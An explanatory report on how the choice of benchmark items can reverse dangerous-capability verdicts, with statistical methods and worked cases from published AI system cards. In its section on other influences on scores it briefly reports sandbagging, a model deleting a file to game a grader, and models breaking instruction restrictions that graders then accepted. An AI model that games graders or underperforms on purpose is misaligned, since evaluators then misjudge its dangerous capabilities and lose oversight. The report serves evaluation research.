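# How dangerous-capability verdicts depend on which benchmark items are sampled

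## Thresholds, item banks and test forms

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence model could help to cause severe harm, for instance by guiding a novice towards a biological weapon or by breaking into computer networks. Developers and outside evaluators, including some government institutes, run these tests before a model's release. Many of the tests are benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks scored as a percentage. The developer compares the score with a threshold. If the score reaches the threshold, the model needs stronger safeguards, more testing or a delay; otherwise, the developer can release it with ordinary protections.

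Every benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have asked. A different selection might have given a model a different score, and near the threshold a small difference can reverse the verdict. Estimating how often this happens is a problem in the statistics of testing, which takes much of its vocabulary from school and professional examinations.

### From threat model to verdict

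The percentage comes late in a chain of reasoning. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) starts with the decision. In its running example, an official must choose whether to allow the deployment of an AI system and worries about attacks on critical infrastructure. The next step is a threat model, which describes who might do the harm and how. Here the official fears insiders, specifically software developers who work at the infrastructure and have no background in cybersecurity.

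The threat model determines the capability of concern. These insiders can already program and know the site, so help with either adds little to the danger. They lack the skill of moving from one machine to the next inside a network. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, follows the same reasoning in defining a capability as dangerous if it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Gekker and colleagues then set a threshold for their example, which is that the system can write code that spreads through the network and does damage 10% of the time.

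Whether a system reaches a 10% threshold can depend on which attempts and target networks evaluators choose, since a system that succeeds on 10% of one set of tasks might manage 6% or 14% of another. Gekker and colleagues note that software vulnerabilities are too varied for any test to include them all, and ask how evaluators could know that a test has enough similar challenges for failure on every one to rule out the capability. They advise including enough overlapping tasks that luck becomes an unlikely explanation. This advice is based on their judgement as practitioners, and they leave experimental validation to future work.

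The consequences of a verdict depend on the developer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that some developers' safety frameworks attach a set of safeguards to each capability, while others call for a second assessment of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Experts usually weigh the score along with other evidence. A threshold can also be a looser standard than a number, such as the performance of a human expert. Sampling error is easiest to study when the threshold is a fixed score, because the score alone then determines the verdict.

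### Items, banks and forms

An *item* is one scored question or task in a benchmark. The *item bank* is all the items from which evaluators can draw a test; a testing glossary from National Academies Press uses the term "item pool". A *form* is the set of items that a model receives on one occasion.

Some test forms are deliberately smaller than the item bank. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers may begin with a subset of a large benchmark and run the full set if the first results come close to an area of concern. This saves money, but if the model happens to do worse on the subset than it would on the full set, the low score gives the developer a reason to stop testing.

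In other cases the developer uses every item in a published benchmark. The benchmark is then the test form, and the bank is the wider stock of similar items that its writers might have produced. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the larger population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider margins of error because they account for the selection of items. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is usually the relevant measure for decisions about danger, because a malicious user will not ask only the questions in the benchmark.

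The *cut score* is the fixed score at which the verdict changes. The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) groups scores at the cut with those above it, and this report does the same. A model that scores at or above the cut has *crossed*, and the developer treats the capability as present. A model that scores below the cut has *cleared*, and the developer treats the capability as ruled out. "Pass" and "fail" would be ambiguous because a high score on these tests is an obstacle to release.

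Suppose a bank holds 400 items, and a model always answers the same 220 (55%) correctly and the other 180 incorrectly. The model crosses the threshold if it scores at least 50%, which is 20 correct answers on a 40-item form. One evaluator draws 40 items at random, 19 of which the model can answer. It scores 47.5% and is cleared. A second evaluator draws another 40 from the same bank, 24 of which the model can answer. It scores 60% and is judged to have crossed the threshold. The model did not change between the two tests. Replacing one item it missed on the first form with one it can answer would have made the verdicts agree.

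The 55% is the model's *bank score*, the average share of the whole bank that it would answer correctly over repeated runs. Averaging makes no difference in the example because the model's answers never vary, but real models are less consistent. Judged by the bank score, the second form gave the right verdict and the first form the wrong one. The *wrong-side rate* is the probability that one random form gives a different verdict from the bank score. The *flip rate* is the probability that two independently drawn forms give different verdicts on the same model.

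The wrong-side rate, *w*, determines the flip rate, which is the probability that two forms disagree. Two forms disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2*w*(1 − *w*). If one form in five put the example model below the cut, two forms would disagree 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. The flip rate is nearly double the wrong-side rate when *w* is small, and it can never exceed one half. It also has the practical advantage that an evaluator can observe a disagreement between two forms without knowing the bank score.

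Educational testing has long used the complements of the flip rate and the wrong-side rate. *Classification Consistency* (Lee, 2022) defines consistency as the level of agreement between classifications on two randomly parallel forms, so the flip rate is one minus consistency. Likewise, the wrong-side rate is one minus classification accuracy. Since most people sit an examination only once, testers usually estimate consistency and accuracy from a single sitting with a statistical model. The method in *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores* (1993) treats scores on two forms as independent given the test taker's true score, which is the counterpart of the bank score. In an evaluation, its estimates were within one percentage point of the actual values in most cases.

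Both rates are limited because they take the bank as the standard of truth. Gekker and colleagues point to a hacking competition that several groups have used to test cyber capability, although some of its challenges have little to do with cybersecurity. Two test forms drawn from such a bank might agree perfectly and still mislead the developer about how dangerous the model is.

### Other reasons for a verdict to move

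The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published guidance called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Under this guidance, an evaluation's protocol includes which items to use, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score the outputs. This report covers only the choice of items. The other influences on a score can be just as large, and they behave differently.

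Variation between repeated runs is the closest to variation from item sampling. A language model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so its score varies randomly even when the items stay the same. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full publication behind the NIST summary, separates this variation within questions from the variation between questions. A single run on a single test form mixes the two. The models in the study averaged roughly 83% on two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. Their answers to any single question were more consistent on Penguins, but their results differed more from one Penguins question to the next. A second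 run on the same questions would therefore change a Formal Fallacies score more, while new questions, each run often enough to average out the inconsistency, would change a Penguins score more.

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, tools or additional training. A model that could solve a task with a suitable prompt may fail it under default settings, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that poor elicitation can lead evaluators to misjudge capabilities badly. A model may also refuse to answer questions on dangerous subjects or deliberately underperform (sandbagging). Poor elicitation, refusals and sandbagging all lower the score on every form, while contamination, the presence of test items in the training data, raises it. Gekker and colleagues cite a hacking exercise in which a model produced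 a command and its correct output without running anything.

Grading can overstate or understate a model's ability. In one reported case, an AI system had to output text identical to a certain file. It deleted the file, output nothing, and received a nearly perfect score. All-or-nothing grading understates the ability of a model that carries out 90% of a procedure correctly and slips at the last step, because it gives that model zero.

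Scores on random forms scatter around the bank score, and a longer form reduces the scatter. Weak prompts, leaked items and faulty graders shift the bank score itself, so a longer form only measures the shifted score more precisely. A bank score therefore describes a model under a given protocol, and the wrong-side rate covers only errors from the choice of items under that protocol.

### Models near the cut

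A model with a bank score of 80% would on average answer 32 items correctly on a 40-item form. To score below a 50% cut and be cleared, it would have to get at least 13 fewer items right than that average, which almost never happens by chance. The model with a bank score of 55% averages 22 and is cleared if it gets at least three fewer right. The sampling error is similar for both models, but it regularly changes the verdict only for the second.

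When the true score is right at the threshold, the verdict is close to a coin toss. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) examines the same problem in manufacturing, where engineers approve a production process if an index computed from a sample reaches a required value. When the true value equals the threshold, the probability of approval tends to one half. More data help when a process is some distance from the threshold but do almost nothing when it is exactly at it. Such cases were common in the paper's data on 880 manufactured dimensions.

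Something similar is likely with AI models. Each generation tends to be more capable than the one before, so a series that starts well below a threshold will come close to it at some point, unless capability jumps past it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer whose model is far from a threshold can accept a modest rise in scores without in-depth assessment, since even a significant measurement error would not put the model near the threshold. This reasoning does not apply to a model that is already close.

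Errors near the cut score can matter, even though few cut scores mark a sharp change in risk and a model with a bank score of 51% is hardly more dangerous than one with 49%. The developer sees only the form score, and a score of 19 out of 40 could come from a model with a bank score of 51% or 58%, so the developer can't tell how far the model is from the cut. Safeguards also tend to come in steps, so a difference of one item can decide whether a model gets a whole package of protections or none of it.

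### The two wrong verdicts

A test form can lead evaluators to clear a dangerous model (a false negative) or restrict a harmless one (a false positive). For any given model, sampling error can produce only one of these errors. The model in the example has a bank score above the cut, so it can only be wrongly cleared, while a model with a bank score of 45%, below the cut, can only be wrongly restricted. Equal wrong-side rates can therefore mean very different expected harm.

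Wrongly clearing a model may release a dangerous capability to the public without the protections it needed. Wrongly finding that a model crosses the threshold delays or limits a useful product, and Gekker and colleagues add that people who have seen a test raise needless alarms may stop trusting it by the time a real risk appears. The Frontier Model Forum considers a missed capability the more serious error and notes that developers may therefore send too many models on to further assessment. A wrong clearance is also less likely to be caught, because a model that crosses the threshold often goes on to more realistic and more expensive tests that may reveal the mistake, whereas clearance can end the inquiry.

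A developer can respond by setting the cut below the level it fears. With a cut of 45%, both forms in the example would have given the verdict "crossed". A lower cut also leads to more restrictions on models that did not need them, and it does not reduce the scatter in scores.

### Ability, difficulty and difficulty spread

The example sorted items into those the model can answer and those it cannot. Real items vary by degrees, which testers describe with item response theory, a family of statistical models in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the test taker's *ability* and the item's *difficulty*. Ability is the test taker's estimated position on a scale, and difficulty is the item's position on the same scale. In the simplest version, a model has a 50% chance of correctly answering an item whose difficulty equals its ability, and a higher chance on easier items.

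Random forms from one bank will differ somewhat in average difficulty, so raw scores on different forms are not comparable, according to the *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* hosted by Maryland's education department. Sorting the items by hand into easy and hard ones does not solve the problem. Keller and colleagues used the results of 22 language models to estimate the difficulty of questions in GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of advanced science questions. Their estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned, so a form with carefully balanced labels could still be unusually hard for a language model.

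*Difficulty spread* is the standard deviation of the item difficulties in a bank or form, a measure of how far they lie from their average. Groups of items can differ in spread even when their median difficulties are similar. In the GPQA-Diamond estimates, the questions labelled as hard for undergraduates, hard for graduates and suitable for experts all had a median difficulty close to zero, but difficulties varied most in the undergraduate group and least in the expert group.

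If the spread of item difficulty is narrow, every item lies close to the ability of a model with a bank score of 55%, and the model gets each one right slightly more than half the time. Any 40 items are then much like any other 40, and most of the variation in the score comes from the model answering inconsistently between runs. If the spread is very wide, the model almost always gets a little over half of the items right and almost never gets the rest right. Another run on the same form gives nearly the same score, but a new form may contain several more or fewer hard items and so give a different score.

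## The thresholds developers have used and the items behind them

Anthropic publishes a system card with each release of its Claude models, which describes the model's abilities and the results of its safety tests. For several tests, the cards from May 2025 to February 2026 give a fixed numerical threshold, the model's score, and the conclusion Anthropic drew from it. Readers can therefore compare each score's distance from the threshold with the error that the choice of items might cause.

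In this period Anthropic assigned every model an AI Safety Level (ASL) under its Responsible Scaling Policy. A higher level meant stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model. Most of the numerical thresholds were for "rule-out" tests. A score below the threshold was evidence that the model did not need the next level of protection, and a score above it meant the model needed closer study.

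### The hard subset of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task comes from a Python project on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model receives a bug report and the relevant code and writes a fix, which is then checked by automated tests. Anthropic used only the tasks estimated to take an engineer an hour or more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 used 42 of these tasks, and the number was 45 from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Each model attempted the whole set ten times, and the threshold was solving more than 50% of the tasks on average.

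The test was meant to show whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, which was a checkpoint in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached that checkpoint. The 45 tasks in the test are a small sample of the software tasks the checkpoint covers, and all are in one programming language.

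The table shows the test results for six models. The last two scores come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 and *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The intervals use the Wilson formula for a proportion, with the number of tasks as the sample size. A "swap" means replacing one task that the model never solves with one that it always solves.

| Model | Average tasks solved | Share | 95% interval | Swaps needed to cross |
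|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 15.4 of 42 | 36.7% | 24–52% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 16.6 of 42 | 39.5% | 26–55% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 18.4 of 42 | 43.8% | 30–59% | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 20.4 of 45 | 45.3% | 32–60% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 21 of 45 | 46.7% | 33–61% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) | 21.7 of 45 | 48.2% | 34–62% | 1 |

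All six models were cleared, and all six intervals include 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 came out shortly before Sonnet 4.6, scored slightly lower, and was also cleared. In nine months, scores rose from well below the threshold to within one task of it.

These intervals are the widest the data allow, because they assume that a model either always or never solves a given task. If a model instead had the same chance of success on every task, ten runs of 45 tasks would amount to 450 independent attempts, and the interval would shrink to about five percentage points on either side of the score. The intervals for the first four models would then fall below the cut, Sonnet 4.5's only just, but those for Opus 4.5 (42–51%) and Sonnet 4.6 (44–53%) would still include it. The correct width is between these extremes, and an outsider would need the results for each task to work it out. Even with the narrowest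 intervals, the last two clearances could have been due to the choice of tasks.

Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 217 of its 450 attempts, and nine more successes would have put it over the threshold. Anthropic tested several versions of the model from different points in training and reported the highest score on each test. The highest of several scores tends to overstate a model's ability, so the verdict that Sonnet 4.6 fell below the threshold is somewhat safer than it looks from the score alone.

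The change from 42 to 45 tasks is a small example of a developer replacing one test form with another. It raised the threshold from 21 tasks to 22.5, although the Sonnet 4.5 card still referred to 42 problems in its threshold. Assuming the new form kept all the old tasks, the effect on a verdict depends on how a model did on the three additions, which the published average for Sonnet 4.6 doesn't show. If the model never solved them, it solved 21.7 of the original 42, or 51.7%, and would have crossed the threshold on the old form. If it always solved them, it solved 18.7 of the original 42, or 44.5%, and would have stayed below it.

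Some of the tasks may also be faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had audited SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, and that many had tests that reject correct solutions. Such a task counts against every model, however capable. If two of the 45 tasks were impossible for this reason, Sonnet 4.6 would have solved 21.7 of the 43 usable tasks, or 50.5%, and crossed the threshold. Opus 4.5 would have crossed it if four were impossible. Anthropic describes the tasks in its subset as "valid", which suggests some screening, and OpenAI's finding does not establish how many of them have this fault. Still, the fault can only make a model look less capable, so it makes a rule-out test more likely to clear the model.

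None of this shows that a different set of 45 tasks would have reversed a verdict. A system card gives the result on one set, and the intervals are inferences from sampling theory about sets that nobody ran.

### Biology tests with other kinds of cut

Anthropic's biology tests produced fewer results close to a simple percentage threshold, but their thresholds took several forms, some of which biased the verdict in one direction.

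The simplest test was a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, written by biosecurity staff at the consulting firm Deloitte. A model would cross the threshold if it matched or beat human experts on 27 of them. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each did so on 17. The 95% interval for 17 out of 33 runs from 35% to 67%, well below the 82% needed to cross. This test had fewer questions than the software test, but its verdict was more secure because the scores were so far from the threshold. However, Anthropic considered the grading, which relied on human experts, unreliable.

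The result was just as clear on VCT, a virology test with images, but there the models scored above the threshold. Anthropic set the threshold at 22.1%, the average score the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found for experts. Claude Opus 4 scored 41.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 47.7%. Even with only 20 questions, a score of 41% would be distinguishable from a true rate of 22%. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer use the test to rule anything out, and kept it mainly to compare models.

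Anthropic set a more demanding rule for LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice benchmark on biological research. It chose four tasks, covering laboratory protocols, DNA sequences, molecular cloning and the interpretation of figures. A model would cross the threshold only if it reached human level on all four. Claude Opus 4 did so on three and fell substantially short on figures. Claude Opus 4.5 scored above the human baseline on protocols (90.7%), sequences (85.2%) and cloning (75.8%), but was also below it on figures (69.2%). Anthropic does not give the number of questions in each task with these scores, so readers cannot calculate confidence intervals from them.

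A rule that counts a model as dangerous only if it succeeds on every part makes clearance more likely. Suppose a model's score on the full item bank exactly equalled the human baseline on each of the four tasks. It would have about an even chance of reaching the baseline on any one sample of items from a task. If the sampling errors on the four tasks were independent, it would reach all four baselines only about one time in sixteen.

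The opposite happens when a single success is enough. Another SecureBio test asked models to design DNA fragments for ten pathogens that would assemble into a virus and escape the screening that DNA suppliers use. In the 2025 cards, one fully successful design that evaded multiple screening methods would have crossed the threshold. Claude Opus 4 could meet one requirement or the other but never both. Each extra pathogen gives the model another chance to cross the threshold. If a model could succeed with 10% of the pathogens in a large bank, a random sample of ten would include none of those about 35% of the time, so failing on all ten is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

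The two long-form virology tasks, each with many subtasks, tested whether a model working as an agent could complete the steps needed to obtain a dangerous virus. Anthropic reported a score based on five attempts, such as the best of the five. A score below 50% ruled out the need for ASL-3, a score above 80% supported it, and a score in between called for further evaluation.

On the first task, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.83, Claude Opus 4.1 0.85, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.89 and Claude Opus 4.5 0.845. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.79, just under the upper threshold of 0.8, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic considered generally less capable, scored 0.84. Read literally, the last two scores would mean that the stronger model needed further evaluation and the weaker one had crossed the threshold. Both models scored clearly above 0.8 on the second task. The difference on the first task had no practical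 effect, because Anthropic was already applying ASL-3 protections to its recent models.

A threshold also needs a fixed rule for combining attempts to be meaningful, because counting only the best of several attempts can change a score by more than sampling error does. On a set of "creative biology" questions, which had no firm threshold, Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45 ± 0.08. When Anthropic counted only the best of 30 attempts at each question, the score rose to 0.81. The company preferred the average because a malicious user couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was correct.

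### Google DeepMind's cyber challenges

Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds in its cyber testing to flag models that may be getting close to a dangerous level. Its benchmark has 50 challenges: 2 "strawman", 8 easy, 28 medium and 12 hard. One version of the paper describing the benchmark reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 challenges, while another reports 11.

The discrepancy is small compared with the sampling error. Twelve out of 50 is 24%, with a 95% interval of 14–37%, and eleven out of 50 is 22%, with an interval of 13–35%. But correcting the count by one challenge would reverse a verdict if the threshold lay between the two scores.

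The mix of difficulties matters more. The total score depends mostly on the medium challenges, which make up 28 of the 50, and swapping the proportions of medium and hard challenges would lower most models' totals. A threshold based on the hard challenges alone would avoid this but rest on 12 items, each worth more than eight percentage points. A model that solved six of the 12 would have a confidence interval of roughly 25–75%.

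### How far the cuts decided the releases

No single test determined the safety level of a Claude model. Anthropic describes a process in which one internal team tests the model and writes a report, which a second team reviews and criticises. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's scaling policy, then decide. Besides benchmark scores, they consider interviews in which experts probe the model, trials with human participants, outside assessments and trends during training.

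Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, although one trial result was in the range it considered acceptable. In the trial, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Those with access to Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic had estimated that a ratio up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant danger, but it thought 2.53 was too close to the 2.8 limit to rule out ASL-3.

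Its caution was statistically reasonable. The group without the model averaged 25%, give or take 13 percentage points. Moving that average to the top of its margin would lower the ratio to about 1.7, and moving it to the bottom would raise the ratio to about 5.3. Both thresholds fall within that range. This error comes from the choice of participants, but it affects a verdict in the same way as using a small set of items.

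Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2 although it had crossed one threshold. Anthropic's second test for the software checkpoint was a task from the evaluation organisation METR, in which the model writes a program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. The threshold was success in 20% of attempts. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts (33%) and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29 (28%), so both crossed it, though both stayed below the threshold on the hard subset of SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic responded that the task was saturated, meaning too easy to be informative, and no longer valid for ruling the capability out.

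The METR task is an extreme case of a short form because it has a single item. Repeating it 46 times gives a fairly good estimate of how often Opus 4 can do that task, but no number of repetitions gives information about how the model would do on a different task of the same length.

By September 2025 Anthropic had stopped treating the 50% threshold as the boundary of the checkpoint. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 45.3% on the hard subset, officially below the threshold, but Anthropic wrote in the model's card that its models were "arguably at this point" and that it had met the ASL-3 security standard accordingly.

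The policy had a further threshold, AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. One of the tests for this capability was a collection of small research projects, and a weighted average score below 0.6 would rule it out. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, so the test did not rule the capability out, but Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the threshold. With slightly different projects or weights, the model might easily have scored below 0.6.

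Under the stated rule, a score above 0.6 called for closer scrutiny, so Anthropic turned to a survey of 18 of its technical staff, mostly heavy users of Claude. None believed the model could replace a junior researcher. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 had not reached AI R&D-4, and noted that the model had barely passed the benchmark thresholds.

The survey would also rule out the capability if fewer than half the participants thought the model could do the whole job and their median estimate of its effect on productivity was below a factor of three. The median was a factor of two (a 100% improvement), but the mean was a factor of 3.2 (220%), so the second condition would have failed if Anthropic had used the mean. None of the 18 participants thought the model could do the whole job, which is stronger evidence because it is much further from the threshold. Both results came from Anthropic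 employees, who were judging their own company's model.

Another result for Opus 4.5 was just as close to its threshold. In a trial with PhD-level experts, those who used the model to plan the reconstruction of a difficult virus scored 1.97 times as high as those without it. Anthropic had set a ratio above 2 in advance as an important signal of increasing capability. A second signal, an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors per plan, was further off, as the plans averaged 5.8. The company decided against ASL-4 protections but acknowledged that the case for that decision was less clear than it would have liked.

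Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same ASL-3 protections as Opus 4.6, mainly because it scored at or below the level of Opus 4.6 on most automated tests. Sonnet 4.6 scored 21.7 out of 45 on the hard subset, narrowly missing the threshold. A score of 23 would have crossed it but had little effect, because the corresponding protections were already in place.

### Fixed cuts and wider judgement

Anthropic's main argument for relying on judgement is that its tests cover only part of the capability in question. The research projects are short and well defined, while a junior researcher has to work for weeks, set intermediate goals and collaborate with colleagues. A model could therefore do well on every project and still be unable to do the job. Sampling more projects of the same kind would make the score more precise but leave those parts of the job untested.

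Judgement also lets evaluators discount scores they know are misleading. Anthropic found that models could do very well on some computational biology tasks by looking up published results, which defeats the purpose of a test about new pathogens. In a programming test, recent models often broke restrictions in the instructions, but the automatic grader accepted the results. Under a fixed rule, both sets of scores would have counted as signs of dangerous ability.

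A developer can nearly always find a fault in a test once a model has crossed its threshold. Anthropic called the METR task saturated only after both new models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic may well be right, since the task is a single exercise and a poor stand-in for a wide range of software work. But the same objection would have applied if the models had stayed below the threshold, and Anthropic would have had less reason to raise it.

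Zvi Mowshowitz, an outside commentator, made a broader complaint in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a newsletter article about that model's system card. He wrote that the formal tests had stopped being very informative and that Anthropic was relying on "vibes and holistic ad hoc conclusions". He objected particularly to the use of a staff survey once the rule-out tests for autonomous research no longer worked. Yet he agreed with the decision to release the model under ASL-3, and thought that other developers had worse systems. In his earlier article *Claude Opus 4.5*, he had called the choice of ASL-3 for that model "a non-trivial decision".

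A forum post, *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, makes a similar case with figures. One experimental set-up with Opus 4.6 made a program run 427 times faster, in a test where the threshold was 100 times. According to the post, the verdict on autonomy then rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff and on general impressions. The author credits Anthropic with being open about the problem. No plausible choice of items would bring a factor of 427 below 100 on the same kind of exercise, so the disagreement is over what the exercise measures.

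The public also cannot check some thresholds. Anthropic withholds certain thresholds and results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because they are sensitive, although it shares the full assessment with outside partners who test its models. Other tests have no clear threshold. For example, Anthropic said it did not know how high a score on its creative biology questions would have to be to cause concern.

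Wider judgement based on many tests makes verdicts more stable, because an unlucky selection of items on one test will usually not change the decision. This advantage shrinks when most of the tests are saturated and the remaining evidence comes from one or two close results, as happened with Opus 4.5. Wider judgement also makes it hard to estimate how often the decision would change with different items, because nobody can rerun the judgement on a thousand hypothetical sets of scores.

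Anthropic avoided the problem for AI R&D-4. Reaching that threshold would require ASL-3 security and a written argument that the risk from a model pursuing its own goals was acceptably low. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to writing such a report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had reached the threshold. The company said this would spare it difficult decisions about borderline cases. By the time it released Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, it had both measures in place and described itself as being in a "gray zone" where the distance to the threshold was unclear. Later that month, it rewrote the whole policy around safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

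When a developer applies the precautions whatever a model scores, models scoring 0.604 and 0.596 are treated the same. The drawback is extra work on models that the evaluation would have cleared. This is acceptable when the precautions are a report and a level of security the company already maintains, but it would be much harder to accept if they included delaying a release or withholding a model from the public.

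## What sampling theory predicts for percent-correct scores

The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the hard subset of SWE-bench Verified is 34–62% if the model either always or never solves a given task, and 44–53% if it has the same chance on every task. Sampling theory connects these two cases and gives some idea of where a real model lies between them. It also gives the probability that an error in the score will reverse the verdict.

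### Which accuracy a verdict needs

An interval's width depends on what the evaluator wants the score to estimate. Keller and colleagues computed intervals for benchmark accuracy (on the fixed set of questions) and generalized accuracy (across all similar questions). They used 22 models' answers to GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite.

The simplest method estimates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question results by the square root of the number of questions. On GPQA-Diamond, this made the intervals for benchmark accuracy much too wide because it treats differences between questions as error, even though a repeat of the benchmark would use the same questions. The same intervals were valid for generalized accuracy, and running each question several times narrowed them.

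A generalized linear mixed model, which estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each question, narrowed the intervals again. It treats the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution. It needs more assumptions about the data, some of which the evaluator can check. It does not help a developer who compares the raw percentage with a cut score, because the choice of method does not change how much that percentage varies from one test form to another.

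A release verdict usually needs generalized accuracy, because the benchmark only stands in for what a malicious user might ask. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, considers a fixed set of questions the right target only when the questions themselves matter, as with a driving theory test whose questions are published or an attempt on an important open problem.

*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives the fixed set a larger role, including comparing two models on the same problems and auditing an item bank. Some dangerous-capability tests also suit a fixed set. If the ten pathogens in SecureBio's DNA test were the only ones a developer feared, there would be no larger set to sample from, and a model's failure on all ten would be strong evidence of safety. A fixed set is also easier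 to check, because a second laboratory can rerun the same items.

One objection to generalized accuracy is that nobody drew the questions at random from anything. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) bases its analysis on a larger universe of questions that it describes as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". An item bank partly avoids this problem because it exists and a computer can draw forms from it at random, so sampling theory applies directly to the wrong-side rate. Generalizing from the bank to real attacks still depends on judgement.

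### The variance of a form's score

Suppose an evaluator draws *n* items at random from a large bank and runs the model *r* times on each. Let *p* be the model's chance of answering a given item correctly on one run. The average of *p* over the bank is the bank score, *m*. Two quantities then determine the scatter:

- *B*, the variance between items, is the average of (*p* − *m*)².
- *W*, the variance within items, is the average of *p*(1 − *p*).

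The model's average result on one randomly chosen item varies for two reasons. The item may be easier or harder than most, which contributes *B*. The model may also be lucky or unlucky in its runs, which contributes *W*/*r*, because averaging over *r* independent runs divides that variance by *r*. By the law of total variance, the two contributions add up. The form's score is the average of *n* such results, so its variance is

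(*B* + *W*/*r*) / *n*.

The square root of this is the standard error of the score. Wang calls the part from *B* "data noise" and the part from *W* "prediction noise".

For a given bank score *m*, a larger *B* means a smaller *W*, because *B* + *W* = *m*(1 − *m*). Multiplying out the definitions gives *B* = (average of *p*²) − *m*² and *W* = *m* − (average of *p*²), and the average of *p*² cancels when the two are added.

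With one run per item, the variance of the score is therefore *m*(1 − *m*)/*n*, where *m* is the bank score and *n* is the number of items. The spread of item difficulty doesn't affect this variance if average accuracy stays the same. For example, the variance is the same whether the model has a 55% chance of getting each item right or always gets 55% of the items right and always misses the rest. However, item response theory shows that spread can change the average accuracy of a model with a given ability.

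Extra runs on the same items reduce only the part of the variance that comes from *W*. They help a lot if the model is inconsistent on every item, but not at all if its answers never vary. So for a fixed total number of runs, new items are at least as good as repeats, as long as new items are available and cost no more to run.

### Drawing from a finite bank

The formula so far assumes a bank so large that drawing one item hardly changes what remains. When a form of *n* items is drawn without repeats from a bank of *N*, *B* is multiplied by (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1), or about 1 − *n*/*N*, because a longer form includes more of the bank. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), a paper on shortening benchmarks, gives the same exact factor. *W* does not shrink, because a new run can turn out differently even on an item the form already includes.

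For a form of 40 items from a bank of 400, the correction lowers *B* by only 10% and the standard error by at most 5%. It halves *B* when the form uses half the bank. When the form uses the whole bank, as with benchmark accuracy, *B* is zero and only the inconsistency between runs remains. Generalized accuracy assumes an infinitely large bank, so the correction does not reduce *B*.

The table applies the formula to the earlier example, in which a model with a bank score of 55% on a 400-item bank takes a 40-item form with a cut score of 50%. The wrong-side rates use a normal approximation.

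| Chance of a correct answer | *B* | *W* | Standard error, 1 run | Wrong-side rate, 1 run | Standard error, 10 runs | Wrong-side rate, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% on every item | 0 | 0.2475 | 7.9 points | 21% | 2.5 points | 2% |
| 90% on half the items, 20% on the others | 0.1225 | 0.1250 | 7.7 points | 21% | 5.5 points | 18% |
| 100% on 220 items, 0% on 180 | 0.2475 | 0 | 7.5 points | 20% | 7.5 points | 20% |

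With one run, the three banks are almost indistinguishable. The small differences come from the finite-bank correction, which applies only to *B*. With ten runs, the wrong-side rate falls to 2% in the first bank, barely improves in the second and stays the same in the third. An evaluator could distinguish these situations from the results for each item, but not from the average score alone.

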